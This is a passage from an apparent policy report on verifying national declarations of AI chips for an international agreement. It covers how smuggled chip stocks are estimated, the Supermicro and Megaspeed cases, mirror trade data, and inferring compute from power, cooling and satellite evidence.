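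Lenders' lists of the servers that secure their loans are normally private, and they don't cover the largest owners. Microsoft's bonds, for example, are unsecured, so its bondholders have no claim on particular servers and don't need a list. In a country where state banks finance the data centers, the government could also tell those banks what to hand over.

Insurers need to know the value and location of what they cover, and an owner who leaves out some machines risks having a claim refused. But a policy may cover a whole data center for a single sum, and a government may not insure its property.

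Tax records could be better evidence of purchases. A US law of July 2025 restored the option to deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in the first year, according to edgar.tools' *Income Taxes*. A company that takes this deduction has a reason to report every server it buys, and to report the full cost in that year. Tax offices usually keep such records secret, so an agreement would have to provide for access.

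### Chips counted twice, or not at all

The Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, held about 250,000 H100e in September 2025. Epoch AI reports that Crusoe and Blue Owl own all or part of the site, that Oracle buys the chips and that OpenAI uses them. If Oracle declared the chips it owned and OpenAI declared the chips it used, the national total would include Abilene's chips twice. If each assumed that another company would report the chips, the total would omit all 250,000 H100e.

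This could happen often, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains. Lease accounting adds to the confusion. A company that leases servers records them as its own property under a finance lease, but under an operating lease it records only a right to use them, and they stay on the lessor's books. A declaration should therefore make one party, probably the site operator, responsible for each chip and record the owner separately.

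The Oracle error that Epoch AI corrected in April 2026 was also a double count, with the same chips listed under both Oracle and "other". This inflated the owners' combined holdings by Oracle's share, about 1 million H100e. The correction brought the total back into line with Epoch AI's separate estimate of computing capacity sold.

Inspectors could compare owners' registers with sellers' totals, but a double count can hide an omission. If a state lists 50,000 chips twice and conceals 50,000 others, its total will still match the sellers' figures. A search for repeated serial numbers would reveal the double count.

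A parent company's accounts combine subsidiaries in different countries. American cloud companies often build data centers abroad, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, so their worldwide totals cannot be compared with one country's declaration. Other chips may not appear in the parent's accounts at all. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI but does not include OpenAI's assets in its own. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, xAI's data center in Tennessee, and how much of it appears in xAI's books depends on the terms of the venture. Inspectors should ask for a separate register for each legal entity and site.

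### State and military owners

Armies and intelligence agencies do not publish accounts like Microsoft's, and their internal lists may be poor even where nobody is hiding anything. The Department of Defense's 2015 guidance says auditors had repeatedly found that the US government "cannot determine that all assets are reported". The department held almost three-quarters of the government's $1.2 trillion of inventory, equipment and buildings. In 2020 Heflin and colleagues wrote that the Army still had problems to fix before its accounts could pass an audit.

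Company records should cover most state-backed computing. Nvidia attributed about 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025 to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the United States support, and Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of these projects. Those companies should have asset registers and invoices, and often lenders. If a defence ministry bought a cluster for itself, inspectors might have only the supplier's invoice, and the ministry could keep its name off that invoice by buying through a front company.

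## How can smuggled and diverted chips be counted?

Smugglers also use front companies. A company in Singapore or Malaysia buys Nvidia servers lawfully, then sends some of them to a buyer in China, where American rules bar their sale. This is called diversion, and it means the seller's records list the servers under the wrong country.

A Chinese declaration that matched every lawful sale could still leave out about a third of the computing capacity in the country. China's lawful imports and domestic output come to about 1.37 million H100e, based on ChinaTalk's figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025.

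Even if the Chinese government knows where smuggled chips are, it may not want to list them. Selling them is legal inside China, so their owners have little to fear from Chinese police. But a declared serial number would let the server maker identify the first buyer, and American prosecutors might then find the broker. South Africa withheld its uranium suppliers' names for much the same reason. Negotiators who want these chips declared may have to promise that nobody will use the list in court, and the United States might refuse to agree to that.

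Still, a government that claimed not to know about smuggled chips would have to explain why some appear in its own records. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* cites invoice records from China's tax authority showing that Sharetronic, a server company, bought almost 300 servers with banned Nvidia chips and sold them to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that traces illicit trade, used Chinese government records to find 56 restricted chips that universities and institutes had bought in about six months. Inspectors could ask the government to search the same records for every restricted server model.

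### Adding up the known cases

Epoch AI made two estimates of the smuggled stock, one from chips leaving lawful supply chains and one from the market inside China. For the first, it used indictments and news investigations to list twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 280,000 H100e. Those involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nine-tenths of that.

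Some of these chips may never have reached China. For Supermicro, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is weaker, it assumes anything from none to all. It then subtracts roughly another 20 percent in case the reports are wrong. The table applies these steps using the midpoint of each range but, for simplicity, does not reduce the smaller cases.

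| Case | Alleged H100e | Midpoint that reached China |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 55,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Sum | 280,000 | 189,000 |
| After the 20 percent discount | | about 151,000 |

The last step allows for smuggling that nobody has reported:

total smuggled = known chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

| Share detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
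|---|---|
| 10% | 1.51 million |
| 25% | 604,000 |
| 60% | 252,000 |
| 80% | 189,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation gave a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate, from 80 percent to 10 percent, moves the estimate across nearly all of that range.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 percent, partly because studies estimate detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It gives the top of its range as 80 percent in the main text and 60 percent in a note. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. That argument is fair, but large schemes are presumably easier to notice than small ones. If so, using the same rate to scale up the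 two huge cases and the small ones would exaggerate the total.

### Counting the resellers

Epoch AI calculated the resale estimate by multiplying the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Vendors are easier to find than smugglers because they need customers. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips.

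Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which gives a total of 117,000 chips. Some companies arrange their own smuggling without a vendor. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 82 percent of smuggled chips go through vendors, which raises the total to about 143,000.

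There was less reporting on vendors in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range to between 20 and 200 vendors. It also allowed for much larger vendors between April and July, when the United States had restricted sales of the H20. The Financial Times had reported that over $1 billion of chips entered China in those months, and that one seller handled almost $400 million. For the two years together, the resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

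The weakest input is the volume per vendor, since the top of its range is nearly 60 times the bottom. Vendors may exaggerate their stock to attract buyers. They may also sell to one another, in which case the same chip is counted twice.

Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Both estimates have a long tail of very high values, so averaging them raises the median.

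Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors are independent, but the estimates share some evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale data, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips in the Financial Times report came from the Supermicro scheme. The true range is therefore probably somewhat wider. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that smugglers moved more than 300,000 H100e, but its own model implies about a 5 percent chance that the total is below 290,000.

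### Three estimates with common inputs

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, modelled two smuggling routes in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In one, shell companies bought small quantities of chips from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies bought large quantities and sent part of them on to China. The median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk used that number for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025.

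| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total | Inputs in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 H100e | Not covered | | |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e | CNAS's result for 2024; Financial Times report; Supermicro case |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 663,000 H100e | CNAS's vendor numbers and volumes; Financial Times report; Supermicro case |

Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure to H100e, treating about a third of the chips as older A100s. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e. With Epoch AI's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 452,000 to about 415,000.

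ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates differ mainly for 2025. Epoch AI's median for that year is 280,000 chips, and ChinaTalk's is 216,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about half the chips were the faster Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

The three estimates share inputs, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. If CNAS misjudged the number of vendors or what they sell, the error carries over into both later estimates. The estimates are also sensitive to single events. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, when prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

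CNAS also tried a more direct count by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock in those listings implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS described the data as patchy and probably unreliable.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and a former sales manager has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026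 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026).

Sun's plea is good evidence that servers were diverted, but the amount is still only alleged. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, all from April and May 2025. For the rest, prosecutors argue that the Southeast Asian company could not have stored or used so many servers, and that most of them went to China. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, $510 million would be about 29,000 H100e, compared with 141,000 for the whole $2.5 billion.

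Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over illegal exports of AI servers to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). They reportedly include an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, and prosecutors allege that they helped forge documents. If so, inspectors can't assume that a supplier's files are genuine just because the supplier is foreign, and would need to compare Nvidia's files with the server maker's and the shipper's. Smugglers have also deceived people making on-site checks of exported servers, so a record of a successful visit is weak evidence of where the chips are now.

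### Megaspeed as a small completeness check

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out AI chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centers. Its customers include the Chinese company Alibaba, which American rules allow as long as the chips stay outside China. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, according to customs data that Bloomberg obtained and Thairath Online summarised. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. An inspector would begin with a subtraction:

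136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000 unexplained

That is 37 percent of the imports, and as many chips as the state hid in the earlier example. Here, the chips passed through a single company.

Before treating the gap as smuggling, inspectors would have to exclude several innocent explanations.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The chips were in transit or still in crates | Arrival dates, warehouse receipts and a second count |
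| Nvidia did not visit every site | Leases, power bills and insurance policies |
| Malaysia and Indonesia both recorded the same servers | Serial numbers and re-export papers |
| The customs data and Nvidia's catalogue used different units | The server makers' parts lists |
| Megaspeed resold or returned chips lawfully | Invoices, confirmed by the buyer or supplier |

A difference in units could explain much of the gap. More than half of the imported chips were reportedly Blackwells. If the customs data counted each Blackwell as two chips, as Jensen Huang's slide did, the 68,000 "chips" could have been as few as 34,000, and the gap could shrink from 50,000 to as little as 16,000. There is no sign that this happened, and an inspector could check in an afternoon using the parts lists.

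Delay looks less convincing as a full explanation. According to a summary by Crypto News Navigator, most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report, and Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand of them. But a data center waiting for power may leave servers in crates for months, and an early visit by Nvidia would have missed later deliveries.

Investigators have not published an answer. The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and federal agents visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. In November 2026 the case was still a criminal investigation. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*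 (2026) reports that Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases and in February 2026 found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed an offence.

Megaspeed says that it takes export controls seriously and that it has cooperated with the American authorities. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census that recorded serial numbers could settle most of the entries in the table above if someone other than Megaspeed's lawyers could repeat part of it.

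Even a confirmed shortfall would show only that 50,000 chips had left Megaspeed's sites or never reached them, not that the chips were in China. If Malaysia, Indonesia and China had all filed declarations with serial numbers, inspectors could search the three lists for the missing chips.

### Comparing two countries' customs records

Mirror trade data can reveal smuggling that no prosecutor or journalist has noticed. Analysts compare the exporting country's records with the importing country's records of the same trade and look for discrepancies. In September 2026, Juniewicz reported a $3.2 billion gap for servers going from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. This gap is consistent with smuggling on a large scale.

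Export and import records can disagree when smugglers need to lie in only one country. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since 2025, so a smuggler there has reason to disguise the cargo. The importer in China can describe the same servers accurately, because China does not ban the trade. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they intercepted another shipment labelled as electric components (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)). If such a shipment had reached China, Malaysia would have recorded an export of components, and China might have recorded an import of servers.

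Lawful trade can produce the same pattern. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made, and exports by the destination the exporter gives. If a factory in Malaysia sends ordinary servers to Hong Kong and a trader there sells them to a Chinese company, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. Supermicro's new plant in Johor, Malaysia, began shipping by the end of 2024 and could produce up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). If an ordinary rack cost $100,000, which is only a guess, the plant would produce $3.2 billion worth of racks in less than seven months at full capacity.

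Analysts can test this explanation by checking whether Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore rose by a similar amount. They can also divide the value of each Chinese import entry by the number of servers, because Sharetronic's restricted servers cost about $300,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. Other differences are probably too small to explain the gap between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion. These include freight and insurance, which import values normally include and export values do not, and shipments that leave in December and can arrive in January.

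If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers, it would be about 100,000 chips at the prices in the Supermicro case. But smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. If Chinese importers declared what they had paid, the number would be between 50,000 and 70,000. Adding these chips to Epoch AI's 660,000 could count many of them twice, because they may belong to cases already on its list.

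Mirror data also miss a lot, because smugglers leave no gap when they falsify the papers in both countries or carry chips in luggage. Records of individual shipments are more specific but cover far less. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap.

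### Replacing the assumed detection rate

A first declaration could give inspectors something that the present estimates lack, a way to measure how much of the smuggled stock they are seeing. Suppose investigators hold a confidential list of 2,000 serial numbers from chips that smugglers brought into a country. If 1,500 of them appear in that country's declaration, the declaration covers about 75 percent of the smuggled stock. If it contains 300,000 smuggled chips in all, the true number would be about

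300,000 ÷ 0.75 = 400,000

Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from tagged animals. The method works only if listed chips are as likely to be declared as unlisted ones. A government would take care to declare any server that a public indictment had identified, so investigators would have to use serial numbers they had never disclosed.

The chips would also have to still be in the country. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. Unless inspectors could trace such sales, they would overestimate how many chips the state had left out of its declaration.

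## How much can power, cooling and construction records reveal?

A smuggled chip draws as much power and gives off as much heat as a legal one. Inspectors could therefore use electricity bills, satellite images and building permits to look for chips that sellers' records don't show as being in the country.

### From electricity to chips

A data center's meter records the power for cooling, lighting and electrical losses as well as for the computers. To remove these overheads, analysts divide by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power, which is the electricity its computers use. They then divide by the power that each installed chip needs:

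chips = facility power ÷ PUE ÷ IT power per installed chip

Each installed chip requires more power than it draws itself, because its server and the network also use power. An H100 alone draws 700 watts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 MW with their servers and network, or 1.5 kW each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a lower figure of about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW each.

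PUE also varies. According to Epoch AI, Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, while an industry survey found an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more.

Colossus, xAI's first large data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is a useful test because its chip count is public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists its capacity as 200,000 chips and its planned grid supply as 300 MW. The table treats every chip as an H100.

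| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| PUE | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| IT power | 214 MW | 273 MW |
| IT power per installed chip | 1.5 kW | 1.2 kW |
| Chips | 143,000 | 227,000 |

The published number falls inside the range, but the range is 84,000 chips wide. It would be wider if the inspectors had a monthly electricity bill instead of knowing the site's full capacity, because Epoch AI finds that large AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. If Colossus drew an average of 210 MW, it could have from 125,000 to 265,000 chips.

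At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips and divide the metered power by the count to learn how much each chip draws in that operator's buildings. They could then use this figure to interpret the site's old bills, or bills from the operator's other sites, with much less guesswork.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Inspectors may have no electricity bill for an undeclared site. Epoch AI has developed a way to estimate IT power from the outside, which it uses for a public database of large AI data centers. It finds candidate sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It looks for cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

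Analysts then identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which converts these observations into the heat that each unit can remove:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The last term allows for heat from equipment other than the computers, such as power supplies and lights.

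At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The model evidently estimates cooling capacity well, but inferring IT power from it is less certain. Epoch AI's entry for the Omaha site lists only 79 MW of IT power per building, so either the towers have a lot of spare capacity or the entry relies mainly on other evidence.

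Permits can correct or confirm estimates made from the images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though less often at the largest AI data centers. For each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power from different sources, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

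According to Epoch AI, product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of it. This comparison probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same cases. In a further analysis, Epoch AI found that its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, there is therefore a one-in-five chance that the true value lies outside the range of about 71 to 140 MW.

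Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings pose a different problem because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described a database of 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 2026 the database had 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent, so the share that outsiders have located is uncertain.

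Most of these sites are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. Inspectors would probably find fewer public documents in a country whose declaration they had more reason to doubt, so they would have to rely more on images.

### Why power does not fix computing capacity

Newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how much this matters at one site. Google had three buildings running there by mid-2026, and Epoch AI expects two more. It assigns each building the same IT power.

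| Building | Start of operation | IT power added | Computing capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

The site had about 199,000 H100e at 237 MW in 2026. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100e at 395 MW in 2028, so power would rise by two-thirds while computing capacity grew 4.5-fold. The last two rows depend on chips and buildings that do not exist yet, but the first three already show that Building 3 has nearly three times the computing capacity of Building 1.

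An owner can also replace chips without changing the building. If Google refitted Building 1 with chips as efficient as those in Building 3, the site would gain about 71,000 H100e with no increase in power, and satellite images would probably show only delivery trucks.

To convert a site's power into H100e, inspectors need to know which chips it has. When Epoch AI lacks this information, it looks at what the owner was buying at the time and assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold. Its estimates for such sites depend partly on its sales and ownership data, so they are not an independent check on sellers' records.

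### What a history of consumption adds

A single reading shows how much power a site uses now. Monthly bills going back several years can also show when it started, when it grew and whether it shrank before the declaration date. Suppose a utility's records for one site look like this:

| Period | Average power | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 MW | Construction |
| Next six months | 30 MW | The first chips are running |
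| Following year | 60 MW | The owner has added more |
| Last three months before the declaration date | 45 MW | The owner has removed some chips or left them idle |

Inspectors visit and count 30,000 chips, or 1.5 kW of metered power per chip. At that rate, the 15 MW drop corresponds to about 10,000 chips. The owner may have sold them, replaced them with more efficient models or lost a customer, any of which should have left invoices or contracts. Cooler weather can also reduce consumption, so it is better to compare the same months in different years.

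Old utility bills can also contradict an owner's claim about when it installed its chips. Satellite images give only a rough date. Epoch AI concluded that Omaha's first building was running by April 2024 because its roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five. A utility's records would show the month consumption jumped.

Power use that does not fit a building's declared purpose is another reason to visit. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while data centers run around the clock. Many large customers' bills record the month's peak demand as well as total consumption. If a declared warehouse with a peak demand of 10 MW uses 6,500 MWh in a 30-day month, it has averaged 90 percent of its peak, which is very unusual for a warehouse. Monthly bills cannot show what the computers were doing, but more frequent meter readings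 might. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) distinguished training from running finished models in simulated readings taken at least twice a second.

Inspectors should get electricity bills from the utility; in South Africa, they got them from the operator. Scher and colleagues expect states to share electricity data fairly readily, because it is less sensitive than most intelligence. But many governments own their utilities, and such a government could alter both the utility's and the operator's records to hide a data center.

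### Substations, construction, water and heat

Some electrical equipment is visible in satellite images. At Colossus, the local utility had marked two substations on a public satellite image, one of 8 MW and one planned at 150 MW. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists saw a third substation about the same size as the planned one and inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility later gave figures of 8, 142 and 150 MW. The estimate relied on the utility having published the capacity of a similar substation, and the analyst warns that a substation beside a data center may serve other customers. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors, which hides their transformers from satellites.

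The utility's meters would also not record power generated on site. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. A state that generated power on site to avoid the grid would still leave evidence in photographs and in the fuel supplier's records.

Construction is easier to follow than operation, because it changes a large area over many months. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seemed to be nearing completion only in August.

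Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to complete, so if a large site is running on the declaration date, commercial archives should contain images of its construction. A state cannot edit those archives. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how the rows of computers are laid out. In North Korea, similar images revealed a lower storey that landscaping later hid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that documents from data-center suppliers could also expose undeclared sites, since these sites need many specialised parts besides chips.

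Water records are useful only for some cooling systems. A cooling tower carries off heat by evaporating water, and removing 100 MW of heat entirely this way would take about 3,600 tonnes of water a day. A water utility would notice a customer of that size. But air-cooled chillers need little or no water, and Colossus has both kinds of equipment, so low water use does not rule out a large data center.

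Thermal images can show whether a finished building is operating. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. At 3.5 metres per pixel, it showed heat from individual cooling systems and substations. The site uses 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Heat alone does not show that a site contains AI chips, because a bitcoin mine has none and gives off the same kind of heat as an AI data center.

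### How small a site can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten rate the usefulness of satellite images and power records at three sizes of site, and find that both are less useful at smaller sites. The table gives their ratings for sites that nobody has tried to disguise.

| Size | Power | Evidence from above | Evidence from power records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Mostly detectable; large cooling equipment is unusual on such a small building | Visible to the utility, but similar to other industrial loads |
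| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Difficult; hospitals and hotels have the same chillers | Similar to hospitals, supermarkets and cold stores |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Not feasible; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Lost among millions of commercial customers |

The limit of 10,000 H100e comes mainly from one test of a program for recognising data centers. The program found every site above 10 MW in the sample, but the sample included only four smaller sites and the program missed them all. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

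The limit is a level of power, so the number of H100e it corresponds to will rise as chips improve. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Omaha's fifth building, 10 MW of IT power would run about 50,000 H100e. A site that satellites might barely detect in 2028 could then have as much computing capacity as all the hidden chips in the earlier example.

Other users of electricity make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which probably undercounts Chinese sites. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with more than 10 GW of combined capacity. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants can also draw steady power.

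Deliberate concealment weakens the ratings further. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out that someone could do it. Teague and colleagues examined whether 100,000 H100s could be hidden on the seabed. They found that currents would usually disperse the heat too well for satellites to detect it, although ships laying the power cables would be conspicuous. They concluded that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be much easier, because deliveries and staff attract little attention there.

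None of these methods can find chips in storage. A warehouse with 50,000 H100s in crates uses little power beyond its lighting. Stored chips can't train a model until someone installs them, but a state could install them after the inspectors had left.

### Tracking chips or data centers

Two MIRI publications, both with Aaron Scher as an author, give different impressions of how much inspectors can expect from power and satellite evidence. In the 2025 draft agreement, Scher and colleagues rate both methods as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of 10,000 H100e or more. They argue that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs as much power as a small city, and that its transmission lines would be visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and that work would be visible by satellite too. To find data centres disguised as other facilities,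 they propose inspecting every site with an unusually large power supply, including all aluminium smelters.

The earlier report by Scher and Thiergart advises governments to concentrate on tracking chips from the factory onwards. It gives three reasons:

- **Small sites can work together.** A developer might split 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Every site would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart suppose that the split might raise the cost of training by 30 percent, which a state could afford.
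- **Most data centers are irrelevant.** In 2024 more than 80 percent of data-center power went to computing other than AI. Inspecting every large data center would waste effort and could expose classified government networks.
- **Few factories make the chips.** Inspectors could watch fewer than 20 of them more easily than they could search a whole country for hidden buildings.

The two positions are compatible if the hidden chips are in large clusters. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as having no value for clusters of 1,000 H100e or fewer, and Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring data-center construction as well as chips. The two positions differ more on large sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts to a set of dispersed sites, and note that the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each able to generate tens of megawatts or more.

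The Federation of American Scientists also doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers with satellites unless they know roughly where to look. Epoch AI has found several, but usually with a clue. It located Amazon's data centers in Mississippi after a newspaper named the county, and came across other companies' sites while looking for one of Meta's.

But tracking from the factory would come too late for the chips in a first declaration, so inspectors would still need evidence from buildings to find them. That evidence would reveal less if the state had spread its chips across many buildings. If it ran the 50,000 hidden H100s from the earlier example in one building, they would need between 66 and 105 MW, including cooling, which is far above the 10 MW at which detection becomes likely. Inspectors with satellite images and honest utility records would have a good chance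 of finding that building. If the state divided the chips among ten buildings, each building would need between 7 and 11 MW, and inspectors could easily miss most of the buildings.

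## What can intelligence add, and when should inspectors trust it?

Sites that don't show up in satellite images or power bills still need people to buy the servers, wire the halls and guard the doors. Inspectors can learn what those people know by talking to them, or from governments that spy on them. Some of this information will be wrong, and some may be forged.

### What people know that records leave out

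Records can show that a company bought servers, but rarely why the servers are missing from a declaration. A message telling staff to keep a warehouse off the register would show that the omission was deliberate.

The Supermicro smuggling case shows how such evidence can reveal deception that inspectors might miss. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to American prosecutors, the defendants used encrypted apps to discuss quantities, delivery locations in China and ways to deceive the authorities. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed Ting-Wei Sun and another person using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers, which later passed a US Commerce Department audit. An inspector who only read the labels would have matched the dummies to the register. Serial numbers read electronically from running chips would be harder to fake.

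The table gives a judgement of what different sources could offer a chip inspectorate.

| Source | What it could supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defector from a secret programme | Purpose, size and hiding places of the stock | May exaggerate to win asylum; knowledge goes out of date |
| Builder or technician | Address, layout and installation date | May know only one site |
| Finance or procurement staff | The real buyer behind a front company | So few people know that the state can guess who talked |
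| Supplier that refused an order | Name of a would-be buyer | The buyer may have given up |
| Intercepted messages | Intent; transfers that nobody recorded | The agency may withhold the original text |

Refused orders are easy to overlook because they leave no invoice. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) mentions about 150 reports a year of nuclear-related purchase enquiries that were refused. Chip sellers could report refusals too. A buyer turned away by one seller may well have tried others.

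### Whistleblowers

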